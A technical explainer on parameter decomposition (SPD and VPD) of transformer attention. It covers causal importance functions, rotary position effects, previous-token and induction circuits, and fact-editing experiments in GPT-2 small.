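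Gradient estimates are inaccurate in such a case because softmax is almost flat at a weight of 0.9995. The gradient estimate for removing both subcomponents is a fall in the weight of about 0.004, but the real fall is 0.577. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that their own diagrams of information flow, which use gradients, tend to understate the effect of an ablation where softmax is saturated, meaning that one position already has nearly all the weight.

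### Zero importance does not switch attention off

Christensen and Smith point out that attention still plays a part at a position where every query and key subcomponent has an importance of 0. With none of these subcomponents active, every score is 0, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. If the position can attend to 100 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.01, and attention moves the plain average of their value vectors to that position.

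They add this as a caveat to their finding that two sentences about athletes required only 96 active subcomponents of GPT-2 small. It is also why they don't compare that number with results from pruning, which removes parts of a network permanently. The caveat is serious for anyone who reads such counts as the size of a mechanism, because averaging over all earlier positions is a computation, yet it adds nothing to the count of active query and key subcomponents.

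Attention is exactly uniform only when every mask is 0, as in a test that sets each mask to its importance. The definition also covers every mixture of higher masks, which produce many different scores. Zero importance for all queries and keys therefore implies that the output hardly depends on where the head attends, at least within the range the masks can produce.

A head's attention pattern can be irrelevant even when its output is useful. If the value vectors are alike at all positions, every weighted average of them is the same. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* gives an exact version of this, in which a fixed vector added to every value passes through attention unchanged because the weights sum to 1. The pattern can also be irrelevant when the values differ, if later layers don't use the difference.

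A preserved output is therefore weak evidence that the attention pattern is intact. In Christensen and Smith's small two-layer test model, the masked version reproduced the original predictions almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of 0.0001. The second layer's attention patterns also matched closely, at 0.002, but the first layer's diverged by 0.385. This is likely because they counted only the final prediction, and where most first-layer positions attend has no effect on it, so the training didn't require those patterns to stay the same.

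### How rotation makes distance matter

A key subcomponent with the same activation everywhere can still affect attention in the VPD model, because the model's attention scores depend on distance. If they didn't, the subcomponent would be idle, as the comparison with a key bias suggests. The dependence comes from rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that only the difference between the two angles affects their dot product. In the formula for the score, the match U_c · U_c′ becomes U_c · R U_c′, where R is the rotation for the distance between the two positions.

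Suppose the rotation is 30 degrees per position, and the two write directions line up exactly when the key is one position back. Suppose also that the inner activations stay constant and that the pair contributes 3 when the directions line up.

| Distance back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between directions | 30° | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
| Contribution to the score | 2.60 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 1.50 | 0 |
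| Attention weight | 0.256 | 0.383 | 0.256 | 0.085 | 0.019 |

Each of the five positions would get a weight of 0.2 without rotation, but rotation makes the same two always-active subcomponents direct attention to recent tokens. With a single angle, the directions would line up again after twelve positions, but a real head combines many pairs of dimensions that rotate at different speeds. The key bias is no longer redundant with rotation, because a fixed vector added to every key before the rotation doesn't add the same amount to every score.

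Bushnaq and colleagues compute a static interaction strength for every pair, head and distance to see which pairs in the second layer behave in this way. This strength is the rotated dot product of the two write directions, scaled by the lengths of the read directions. They calculate it from the weights, except for the typical sign of each subcomponent's activation, which they take from data. They need the sign because a positive dot product can lower the score if one of the inner activations is usually negative. The strength varies greatly with distance for some pairs and hardly at all for others.

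They then standardise the strengths within each head, arguing that differences in average and scale are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax. This is true of averages, by the rule about constant offsets, but not of scale. Multiplying all the scores by a positive factor can make attention more or less concentrated, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* also proves. For example, doubling the scores 5, 4 and 3 raises the largest weight from 0.665 to 0.867. The standardised strengths are therefore a good guide to which pairs stand out within a head, but a poor guide for comparing how sharply different heads attend.

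A companion measure is the actual term the pair adds to the score on a given text, which is the product of the three numbers described above, with the rotation included. These terms add up to the full score, so one can remove a single pair's term and recompute the attention.

### One subcomponent, several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but the subcomponents of the VPD model aren't divided by head. A query subcomponent has one read direction, which all six heads share, and a write direction of 768 numbers, with a separate block of 128 for each head. Nothing in the method pushes a subcomponent's weight into a single head, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that no query or key subcomponent in the second layer has all its weight in one head. As they acknowledge, this alone is only indirect evidence that the heads share a computation, because a subcomponent can have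 weight in a head without doing anything there.

A model may spread one attention pattern over several heads because several heads attending to the same token could carry more of the information stored there than one head can. A head's value and output matrices together have a rank of at most 128, so the head can read only a small part of the 768-dimensional residual stream.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that different heads read, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. The overlap was close to what random matrices would produce, or slightly lower. For the parts that the heads write to, it was close to the random level or slightly higher. This fits the idea that the heads carry different information, though the researchers call the effects very weak.

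A single causal importance value has to cover all six heads. If a query subcomponent is essential in one head and has no effect in the other five, its importance is 1, and the function cannot mark it as important in that head alone.

### Attention to the previous token

In many language models, at least one head attends mainly to the previous token. In the second layer of the VPD model, head 1 (counting from 0) does this, with about 60 per cent of its attention on that token. Several other heads in the layer do the same to a lesser degree.

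The subcomponents with the largest weights in that layer's query and key matrices are 1.attn.q:316 and 1.attn.k:329. They are also the most often causally important, the first on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the second on 99.8 per cent. In several heads, their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. These observations show only that the weights have the right form for a mechanism that attends to recent tokens.

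Bushnaq and colleagues followed it with an ablation. They removed query subcomponents on a set of prompts and measured the average attention at each distance. Most removals changed it very little, but removing q:316 strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been strong. This links q:316 causally to the behaviour, but it can't single out k:329 as the partner, because ablating a query subcomponent removes its terms with all 48 key subcomponents. To test the pair, the researchers removed only the term for q:316 and k:329 from the score on individual prompts. Attention to recent tokens then collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

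Together, the two tests make a strong case that this pair produces the attention to recent tokens and does so across several heads. The measured outcome was attention, though, and causal importance concerns the model's predictions. The high importance of both subcomponents points to an effect on predictions as well, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from previous-token attention. Some of k:329's importance could even come from a constant part of its contribution, like the 3 supplied at every position in the softmax example. (That a part can be important almost everywhere is also awkward for a method that looks for sparsely used parts.)

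### Attention to punctuation and line breaks

The same query subcomponent, q:316, takes part in a second behaviour through its interaction with 1.attn.k:119, which is strongest at longer distances. This key subcomponent is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and", and it is causally important on 16 per cent of tokens. Since q:316 is nearly always active, the size of the pair's term depends on whether k:119 is active at a position far enough back.

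Head 4 seems to keep attending to such boundary tokens over long distances, while heads 0 and 5 attend to those a few tokens back. Head 1 appears mainly to increase a boundary token's attention to itself. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model uses this information to close brackets, continue lists in the same format, or track whether it is inside a quotation.

All of this comes from inspecting interaction strengths and attention patterns on various prompts. They report no ablation of k:119 or of its pair with q:316, and the uses they suggest are guesses about later layers that they did not trace.

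A single importance value reveals little about why a part shared by the two behaviours is needed. At a given token, q:316 may have an importance of 1 because the model needs to attend to the previous word, to a comma twenty words earlier, or to both. The importances of the key subcomponents can help distinguish these cases, but k:329 is important almost everywhere, so its value rarely rules any of them out.

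### "It is" and "there is"

The query subcomponent 1.attn.q:308 is more selective. It activates strongly on most linking verbs but is important on fewer of them. It is usually important when a word like "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem" or "it was found that". It is usually unimportant after "he", "she" or "they", even though it responds to the verb just as much.

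The formula for the score explains the difference. A query subcomponent can affect the output only by changing attention, and its term in the score is zero or small unless a matching key subcomponent is active at a position it can attend to. In "he was excited", q:308 is active at "was", but no strongly matching key subcomponent is active at any position it can attend to, so ablating q:308 changes little.

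Bushnaq and colleagues identified two partners from the interaction strengths, both mainly in head 3 and less so in head 5. One is 1.attn.k:218, which is active on every "it", and the other is 1.attn.k:485, which is most active on "there" and also responds to "here" and "it". Both respond to "it is", but the pair with k:485 adds less attention there and does not respond to the "it" in "make it probable", as k:218 does. The same four value subcomponents are the most likely to be important alongside either key, while another, 1.attn.v:448, tends to accompany only k:485.

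The mechanism is a crude detector of grammatical constructions. The pair of q:308 and k:218 often adds attention from a linking verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. High importance at a verb can therefore be due to a word that has no grammatical connection to it. This is expected if importance measures what the model relies on, whether or not it should.

The two keys may also be backups for each other, since both raise the same attention score at the "it" in "it is". Bushnaq and colleagues report no ablation of q:308, k:218 or k:485 that would test this. They base their account of the three on activations, interaction strengths and predicted importances. The predicted importances carry some causal information, since the function that produces them was trained on masked runs of the model, but they don't directly test this mechanism.

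In this case, the importance of q:308 at "is" depends on whether an earlier word was "it" or "there", and can't be determined from the activation of q:308 alone. At "there", k:485 tends to be important only if a linking verb follows, so its importance depends on later text, as does the importance of the value subcomponent at "Rome".

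## How can the function take other positions into account?

SPD's original function cannot handle a case like q:308 at "is", because it receives only q:308's own activation there. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this design because it is simple and takes little compute. Each of its small MLPs has 49 parameters.

Two published designs also use information from other positions. Christensen and Smith put one attention layer in front of the small MLPs, while VPD replaces the MLPs with one large transformer that computes the importance of every subcomponent.

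### An attention layer in front of the small MLPs

Christensen and Smith's function works on one weight matrix at a time. It receives the vectors that enter the matrix, one for each position, and turns them into importances in five steps:

1. It makes a copy of each vector and adds a learned encoding of the absolute position (first, second, third and so on).
2. It computes queries and keys from the original vectors, and values from the copies.
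3. It takes the dot product of each query with every key, adds a learned bias that depends on the distance between the two positions, and applies softmax.
4. It averages the values with the resulting weights and joins this average to the position's own copy.
5. Each subcomponent's MLP reads the joined vector, and a hard sigmoid turns the MLP's output into an importance.

For position n and subcomponent c, this gives

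g(n, c) = σ(γ_c(x̄_n)), where x̄_n = [softmax((q_n Kᵀ + r_n) / √d) V, x_n].

q_n is the query at position n, K and V hold the keys and values of all positions, r_n holds the distance biases, and d is the length of the vectors. γ_c is the MLP and σ is the hard sigmoid. V and x_n include the absolute encodings. This attention is part of the causal importance function, separate from the target model's attention, and has one head and one layer.

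The design needs the position encodings to solve the "bank" example. Suppose the vectors at the two instances of "bank" are equal, as they can be in the first layer. Without position encodings, both would produce the same query, match it against the same keys and receive the same average, so their importances would be equal. A distance bias makes the averages differ. Suppose every dot product is 0 and the bias adds 3 to the score of the next token. The fragment has nine tokens, counting the comma, so the next token gets a weight of 0.72 and each of the others gets 0.04. The average at the first "bank" then comes mostly from the comma and the average at the second mostly from "manager", so the MLPs can give the two instances different importances.

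The published algorithm does not mask later tokens in this attention. Its table of distance biases has two rows for every token in the sequence, enough to cover distances in both directions. The function can therefore use the words after "Rome" when it assigns an importance at "Rome".

The function still receives limited information, because each position gets only one weighted average and all the vectors come from the same point in the target model. In the first layer, the vector at "Rome" contains nothing about Anna. The average would have to include both the name before "Rome" and the name near the end of the text, and the MLP would have to determine from this mixture whether the names match. The function also receives nothing from later layers, where other parts may cancel an effect.

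### What the extra attention costs

Christensen and Smith timed the decomposition of their small test model with different inputs to the MLPs. The table gives training iterations per second.

| Input to the MLPs | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 10,240 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner activation only | 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Whole vector at one position | 13 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Attention, standard code | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
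| Attention, optimised code | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The optimised code uses FlexAttention, a tool that generates fast GPU routines for non-standard forms of attention. At 1,024 tokens, an iteration with standard attention takes five times as long as one with the whole vector. The optimised code reduces this to about 1.7 times. The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because memory limits forced the researchers to cut the batch from 64 sequences to 4, so an iteration at 10,240 tokens covers fewer tokens in total than one at 1,024.

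These timings are a poor guide to the computation needed for a language model, because the test model's vectors have only 16 numbers. With longer vectors, the separate MLPs also become large. For GPT-2 small, Christensen and Smith used 768 subcomponents per matrix and MLPs with 64 hidden neurons that read the whole vector. If each MLP has one hidden layer, as in SPD, it needs about 49,000 parameters to read a vector of 768 numbers. The 768 MLPs for a single matrix then have about 38 million parameters in total, while a 768-by-768 matrix has only 590,000 weights.

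The importance function for GPT-2 small had no attention, so the sequence-aware design was tried only on the test model. The omission may have mattered little, since the decomposition of GPT-2 small used just two sentences. "Bryant" and "Woods" each occur in only one of them, so the vector at either name is enough to determine every word that follows.

### One transformer for every subcomponent

In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues use a single network for all 24 weight matrices. At each position, the network takes in the vectors that enter all these matrices. Five of the six vectors in each layer have 768 numbers, and the one that enters the second MLP matrix has 3,072. Over four layers, the total is 27,648 numbers per position.

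At each position, the function rescales each vector to a standard size, joins the vectors and compresses the result to 2,048 numbers. Eight transformer layers then process the sequence. Each layer has 16 attention heads with rotary position encoding, and an MLP with 8,192 hidden neurons. Attention runs in both directions, so every position can use information from earlier and later tokens. A final matrix turns each position's 2,048 numbers into 38,912 outputs, one per subcomponent.

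The function receives activations from all layers, which give it direct evidence of what happened to a subcomponent's effect. If an MLP's nonlinear step removed the effect, this is visible in the vector that enters the second MLP matrix. For a value subcomponent at "bank", the vectors that enter the output matrix at later positions contain the averages that attention produced. The attention weights aren't part of the input, so the function has to infer them.

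A shared network can also coordinate the importances it outputs. It can mark one of two backup subcomponents as important and give the other an importance of 0, or give a query subcomponent high importance only where a matching key is active. SPD's separate MLPs can't do this case by case.

The published settings allow a calculation of the function's size, leaving out a small number of normalisation parameters:

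| Part of the function | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Compression from 27,648 to 2,048 numbers | 56.6 million |
| Attention in eight layers | 134.2 million |
| MLPs in eight layers | 268.5 million |
| Output matrix, from 2,048 to 38,912 numbers | 79.7 million |
| Total | about 539 million |

The function is about 19 times as large as the 28 million weights it helps decompose, and eight times as large as the whole target model. But it has only about 14,000 parameters per subcomponent, less than a third of the 49,000 in the GPT-2 small version, because the subcomponents share nearly everything except the last matrix.

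Training the function also takes a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the target model on about 52 billion tokens, then decomposed it over 400,000 steps of 64 sequences, or about 13 billion tokens. If computation scales with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, training the function took about twice as much computation as training the target model, not counting the masked runs of the target model.

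The function usually has between half and twice as many layers as the target model, though this setting hasn't been studied closely. It is wider than the target model because it has to hold activations from every layer, and larger target models will probably need larger functions.

### Why importances must not go below zero

Both designs end with a hard sigmoid. SPD gave the sigmoid's flat ends a slight slope to help training, and below 0 this slope also affected the masks. A raw output of −5 became an importance of −0.05, so the mask could fall to −0.05 and multiply the subcomponent by a small negative number. The SPD paper argued that this should usually be harmless, since a subcomponent that doesn't influence the output can be scaled below zero as well as to zero.

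In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that negative masks had made training unstable. Their evidence comes from the toy network with 100 input features and 50 neurons. When the importance penalty was too large, SPD had split the network's output matrix into roughly 100 subcomponents, about one per feature, instead of the correct 50. Preventing the masks from going below zero removed most of this false splitting. One possible explanation is that the penalty counted every negative importance as 0, so the function could use negative masks to influence the output without being penalized.

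VPD applies a true hard sigmoid to the masks, so a raw output of −5 now gives an importance of exactly 0. Below 0, the slope of 0.01 remains only in the gradient calculation (a straight-through estimator), and only when the gradient would raise the raw output. Training can therefore raise the importance of a subcomponent that the function has wrongly set to 0, without pushing the raw outputs of the others ever lower. Above 1, the slope remains in the penalty. A raw output of 3 gives an importance of 1 in the masks but counts as 1.02 in the penalty, so training can still reduce it.

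Christensen and Smith also used a leaky hard sigmoid. If they kept SPD's version, the same error could have affected their decompositions.

### Could the function do the model's work?

In principle, a network as large as VPD's function could work out the right prediction itself and then choose masks that make the target model produce it. The subcomponents marked important would then reflect the function's own computation instead of the target model's. Masks that select 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use can carry about 1,400 bits of information, far more than the 16 bits that are enough to identify any token in the vocabulary.

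Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each training text has its own component. That component would produce the right output on its text, and would have an importance of 1 there and 0 on all other texts. One more component would make the parts sum to the real weights. With each mask set to its importance, this decomposition would reproduce every training output, but it would be a giant lookup table in which the importance function identifies the text.

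Christensen and Smith saw a milder form of cheating in practice. When they decomposed a large model on very few texts, training could create new mechanisms in parts of the model that those texts didn't use. The last layer often kept more active subcomponents than it should, which allowed the other layers to be very sparse. In the worst case, a few subcomponents in the last layer could produce "golf" directly, without any of the steps the original model uses.

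To fix this, they replaced only a random subset of layers with masked versions at each step and left the rest of the target model intact. An invented mechanism then can't rely on other layers being altered too, and it may clash with the original layers. VPD does something similar with random subsets of its 24 matrices.

The main protection against cheating is that the function sets only the lower limit of each mask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target model adds 3 to the score for "Italian" through one real subcomponent. The decomposition also contains two spurious subcomponents, one that adds 3 and one that subtracts 3. These cancel, so the subcomponents still sum to the original weights. The function computes that the answer is "Italian" and marks as important only the spurious subcomponent that adds 3.

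With each mask set to its importance, the score is 3, which is correct. With random masks, the real subcomponent and the one that subtracts 3 each run at a random strength, so the score can be anything from 0 to 6, with an average squared error of 1.5. Marking all three as important would remove the error but triple the importance penalty. The best solution is to drop the spurious pair and mark the real subcomponent as important.

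The protection is weaker if training also rewards good output when each mask equals its importance. Christensen and Smith include such a loss because it is less noisy and helps training converge. Bushnaq and colleagues leave it out, saying that near-perfect reconstruction under these masks is easy to achieve in practice but doesn't mean the decomposition captures more of the target model's computation.

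The function could also hide information in many small importances. An importance of 0.1 raises the average mask only from 0.5 to 0.55, but a thousand such shifts could add up. VPD penalizes this heavily late in training. The power p in its minimality loss falls from 2 to 0.4 over the run, so the penalty on an importance of 0.1 rises from 0.01 to 0.40.

Random masks test the average damage, so a spurious mechanism may survive if only rare combinations of masks expose it. VPD therefore also trains with adversarial masks, which are found by searching for harmful combinations.

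### Could later tokens leak into earlier predictions?

Attention in both directions also risks leaking the next word to the masked model. When the function sets the masks at "speaks", its input already includes the next word, "Italian". The masks could carry this information, so the masked model would predict "Italian" using information that the target model never had. A function limited to earlier tokens would avoid this problem, but it would get cases like "Rome" wrong.

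Whether training encourages a leak depends on the training objective. Suppose the target model gives "Italian" a probability of 0.60 after "speaks", and the masked model, using the leaked word, gives it 0.98.

| Model | "Italian" | "French" | "Greek" | Error in predicting the real next word | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0 |
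| Masked model with leak | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

VPD compares the masked model's prediction with the target model's whole distribution, so the extra confidence from the leak counts as a large error. If the goal were to predict the real next word, the leak would cut the error from 0.51 to 0.02. The target model's prediction after "speaks" depends only on the words up to that point, so once the function has enough information to work out that prediction, the next word adds nothing useful.

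The next word is still evidence of what the target model predicted, because a good language model tends to give the real next word a fairly high probability. But the function already has better evidence, since its input includes last-layer activations at the same position, where the prediction is almost complete. Matching the whole distribution therefore removes most of the reward for leaking the next word. The function can still read the target model's prediction in the last layer and set earlier masks to fit it. Only the masks outside the function's control can limit this.

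With each mask set to its importance, the masked model's average error in predicting real next words is 2.99, compared with 2.71 for the target model. This is evidence against a large leak, because masks that freely revealed the next word could have brought the error below 2.71. There could still be a smaller leak that helps the masked model imitate the target model more closely.

A more direct test would keep the text up to "speaks", change the words after it and compute the importances again. The target model's prediction after "speaks" can't change, so the masked model's shouldn't either. If the masked model's prediction moved towards whichever word came next, the masks would be leaking information about that word.

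### Ideas for better functions

Bushnaq and colleagues think their function has a relatively simple architecture for predicting the importance of every subcomponent at every position. They suspect that more sophisticated architectures would be more accurate, and suggest that better functions may help VPD scale to larger models.

They also propose a function that predicts how much accuracy one would have to give up to leave out each subcomponent. The current function mostly sorts subcomponents into needed and not needed, although some affect the model's output a little and others a lot. With the new function, researchers could use the same decomposition to get either a short, rough description of a computation or a longer, more exact one.

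## Does it recover a circuit that is already known?

A decomposition is easiest to judge when researchers already know how the target model works. SPD passed such a test on toy feed-forward networks, but those networks had no attention. The best-understood attention mechanism is the induction head, which predicts "B" after "A" if "A B" occurred earlier in the text. Christensen and Smith trained a tiny transformer that needs this mechanism, decomposed it with their attention-based importance function, and compared the result with the expected circuit.

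### The induction task

Each sequence has 64 tokens. Sixty-two are random draws from a vocabulary of 128, and the other two are copies of a special marker, one at a random place and one at the end. The model has to predict the token that follows the first marker. If the sequence contains "marker, 57" and ends with the marker, the answer is 57.

The target model has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs, and a residual stream of 16 numbers. It adds position vectors to the inputs of the query and key matrices but not the value matrices. Training and decomposition both use only the final prediction.

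The model needs two steps. In the first layer, the answer token attends to the marker just before it and stores the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the position with that information and copies the token's identity. Without the first step, nothing at the answer token's position would distinguish it from the other random tokens.

The query matrix should therefore matter only at the position the attention comes from, and the key and value matrices only at the position it goes to. The table gives the average number of active subcomponents at each position and the number of different subcomponents used across all sequences.

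| Matrix | Expected position | First marker | Answer token | Final marker | Random position | Different subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, layer 1 | Answer token | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Key, layer 1 | First marker | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.183 | 1 |
| Value, layer 1 | First marker | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Query, layer 2 | Final marker | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
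| Key, layer 2 | Answer token | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Value, layer 2 | Answer token | 0.000 | 5.053 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11 |

The recovered circuit is very close to the expected one. The decomposition had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, but five of the six matrices used only one.

The second layer's value matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to copy the identity of the answer token. Christensen and Smith think that a single rank-one part can't clearly distinguish 128 tokens. It is less certain that the 11 subcomponents are separate mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that when a mechanism needs several rank-one parts, the split between them can be arbitrary, because only their sum has to match the mechanism. The split here probably isn't completely arbitrary, since an indivisible block would need all 11 parts every time, and only about five are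 active for a given token.

The stray importance in the first layer's key matrix averages only 0.183 per position, but over the 61 other positions that comes to about 11 active positions per sequence, while all the expected entries in the table add up to about 10. One possible reason is that attention depends on differences between scores, so the key subcomponent may be needed at some positions to keep their scores below the first marker's. If so, nearly all the stray importance should lie before the first marker, because the answer token can't attend to later positions. The published averages don't separate positions before the marker from those after it.

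### What the sequence-aware function added

The first layer's query matrix provides the best evidence that the importance function used other positions. The query subcomponent is active at the answer token in every sequence and almost never at a random position. The answer token can be any token at any position, so the vector entering the matrix there doesn't show that a marker came before it. A function that received only that vector could not have distinguished the answer token's position from a random one.

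The value matrix in the same layer is an easier case. As in the "bank" example, it receives the same vector at both markers, and its subcomponent is active at the first marker but not at the last. The final marker always comes last in the sequence, so the function's own position encodings are enough to distinguish the two.

Christensen and Smith timed simpler importance functions on this task but did not compare the decompositions those functions produce. A local function would probably have marked the query subcomponent as important at nearly every position. The masked model might still have predicted the right token, but the decomposition would not have shown where the first step happens.

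### Why the first layer's attention differs

Counting only the last prediction does not fully explain why the attention patterns differ in the first layer (a KL divergence of 0.385) but match in the second (0.002), because most second-layer attention has no effect on that prediction either.

A likely explanation is that the two queries are needed at different positions. The second layer's query has to be active only at the marker, which can be identified from the token itself. At ordinary tokens it can stay near zero, which leaves attention almost uniform in both the original and the masked model. The answer token can't be identified this way, so the first layer's query has to be active at every position in case a marker came before. The original model then has uneven attention at many positions where the masked model, with that query removed, has uniform attention.

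This is an inference, but the size of the divergence is consistent with it. If the masked pattern is uniform almost everywhere, and the divergence is measured from the original pattern and averaged over all positions, then original attention spread evenly over about 68 per cent of the available positions would give the value of 0.385. An original head that attended only to the previous token at every position would give about 3.2. So the original head is probably quite diffuse at most positions and sharp only right after a marker. Comparing the two patterns at the answer token alone would test this explanation, because they should match there.

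There is also some doubt about how the first layer finds the marker. Christensen and Smith conclude that its key matrix aligns each token with the position after it. Their evidence is that attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.0941 when they removed the position vector from the query's input at the answer token. This shows that the attention depends on position information in the query, but not that the query uses this information to find the previous position.

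With one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each attention score is the product of a number for the attending position and a number for the attended one. The keys therefore always rank in the same order or its reverse. For every position to attend to the previous token, key 4 would have to score higher than key 5 at position 5, but lower at position 6. The order would have to flip at every step, which is possible only if the query's sign keeps alternating. It seems more likely that the key subcomponent responds partly to the marker itself.

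The masks may also help select the answer token. If, to use invented numbers, the second layer's key subcomponent added 8 to the score of every position, the final marker would attend to all 64 positions equally and the mechanism would fail. But if the masks kept the subcomponent only at the answer token, that token would score 8 and all the others 0, so it would receive 98 per cent of the attention. The masked model would then succeed because the importance function had already identified the answer token.

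Random masks would expose such a fault, because the subcomponent would return at random strengths at the other positions. Training included random masks, so an error this crude is unlikely. But the published output losses of 0.0001 come from runs with each mask set to its subcomponent's importance, which can't rule out a milder version of the fault. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that nobody had tested an SPD decomposition against masks chosen to do as much damage as possible.

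### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

The second experiment used GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model with twelve layers. Christensen and Smith decomposed it on two sentences whose last word it predicts correctly: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The importance function had no attention here, so the experiment doesn't test the sequence-aware design. It also doesn't test whether the method recovers a known circuit, because nobody knew in advance where GPT-2 stores these facts.

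The two sentences needed 96 active subcomponents in total. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only on the Bryant sentence, at "obe" (the second token of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one was active only at "Woods". To see whether these subcomponents carried the facts, the researchers went back to the original weights and suppressed the corresponding directions:

W′ = W − (ûᵀWv̂) ûv̂ᵀ.

û is the subcomponent's read direction and v̂ its write direction, both scaled to length 1. (In this notation the activations multiply the matrix from the left, so the column is the read direction and the row is the write direction, the reverse of the earlier examples.) The number ûᵀWv̂ measures how strongly the original matrix connects the two, and the formula subtracts that connection. For example, take a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and let both directions be (1, 0). The connection is 3, so the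 edit changes the 3 to 0 and leaves the other entries alone. Because the amount comes from the original matrix, the test depends on the subcomponent's directions but not on its size.

Suppressing the directions made the correct sport much less likely in the sentence they came from and had little effect on the other sentence. The edit worked best for Bryant when it removed one direction for each of his names. Christensen and Smith suggest that "Kobe" is already strongly associated with basketball, while "Tiger" usually isn't a person's name. Suppressing the link from Woods to golf did not remove the reverse link. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

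As a control, they tried the edits on 100 factual sentences written by GPT-5. Most were largely unaffected, which is useful evidence that the edits don't damage the model in general. The published extract is mostly about landmarks, rivers, books and inventors, with only a few sentences about athletes. Sentences about other basketball players, or other facts about Bryant, would be a harder test of whether the edit removes only one association and leaves closely related ones intact.

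It is less clear where the facts are stored. The researchers also used causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores the output of one MLP at a time to see whether the prediction recovers. The results suggested that the facts could be edited anywhere in the first six layers. They then removed the entire MLP in the layer where editing worked best, and the model still predicted "basketball". They take this as showing "conclusively" that the fact isn't stored there, but the prediction would also survive if another layer held a backup copy. Removing the first layer's MLP does eliminate the prediction, but, as they acknowledge, it breaks the whole model, so this test can't confirm that the fact is stored there.

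### How a decomposition can invent a mechanism

Because training only has to reproduce two sentences, the last layer could learn to write "golf" directly. On a large dataset, this shortcut would cause errors on other texts, but two sentences are too few to reveal it.

The partial reconstruction loss, which masks only a random subset of layers at each step, penalizes the shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-2's earlier layers add 4 to the score for "golf" and its last layer adds 2. A faithful decomposition keeps these contributions, while the shortcut gets all 6 from the last layer.

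| Masked layers | Score with the faithful decomposition | Score with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Last layer only | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Earlier layers only | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The shortcut passes when every layer is masked but fails in the other two cases. Christensen and Smith used two versions of the loss, one with each mask set to its importance and one with random masks. They gave each a weight of 10 and each of the other reconstruction losses a weight of 0.1, so these two partial versions dominated training.

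VPD's subset loss applies the same principle to individual matrices. For each position, it draws a number from 1 to the number of matrices and masks that many at random. Bushnaq and colleagues adopted it mainly to save computation. It takes one forward pass, whereas SPD's layer-wise loss takes one per matrix, which would be 24 for their model. The subset loss also covers more varied combinations of matrices.

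Neither loss determines what happens on texts outside the training set. Vigouroux and Sharkey show this with the toy network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. When they decomposed it using only the second feature, they recovered that feature's weights correctly, but the subcomponents' weights for the other four were arbitrary. Those features were always zero in training, so nothing constrained the weights that read them.

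They found the same problem in a twelve-layer language model similar in size to GPT-2 small. An ordinary decomposition trained only on "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" reproduced both completions, but ablating any of its subcomponents had large side effects on other text. Their method also trains on general text and keeps everything the two prompts don't need in one large remainder. With it, they could erase either completion while changing predictions on other text by a KL divergence below 0.01.

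This result and the mild side effects in the GPT-2 experiment come from different tests, so they may not conflict. Vigouroux and Sharkey ablated whole learned subcomponents and looked for severe effects on more than 100,000 tokens of general text. Christensen and Smith subtracted only the connection present in the original matrix and checked 100 short sentences. Their edit could be precise even if the learned subcomponents were unreliable on other texts.

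### Other known circuits

Researchers had already mapped a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, for sentences such as "Ana and Tom met, and Tom gave the book to", where the model should predict "Ana". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use that signal to steer attention away from the name, and later heads copy the remaining name. Cao and colleagues looked for these steps with their own decomposition method, which trains each matrix to reproduce its local output. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices into 442,368 components without using labels from the known circuit.

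Several steps of the known circuit have matching components. In a known induction head, one query component is active on names and one key component is active on tokens that follow names. Removing both suppresses the head's induction pattern. This head and another that detects repeated names feed into a later head, which steers attention away from the repeated name. Removing one pair of query and key components from that later head suppresses its characteristic attention.

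This is good evidence that parameter decomposition can divide known heads into meaningful parts in a real language model. But the researchers knew which heads to examine, so the result doesn't show that someone could discover the circuit without that knowledge. Some components are also broader than the expected mechanism. One responds to tokens after any name, not just after "John". The method selects components separately at each token, so it doesn't test a function that uses the whole sequence.

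Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model whose known circuit is harder to recover in full. The model receives a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and has to copy the number. It has two attention layers, and they randomly switched off one at a time during training, so each layer learned to copy the number alone. A complete explanation would include both layers.

The decomposition missed many attention subcomponents. To find the gaps, the researchers ablated each recovered subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once in a model made only of the recovered parts. In many cases the ablation did little harm to the full model but clearly damaged the smaller one, so the full model must have had a backup that the decomposition left in the remainder.

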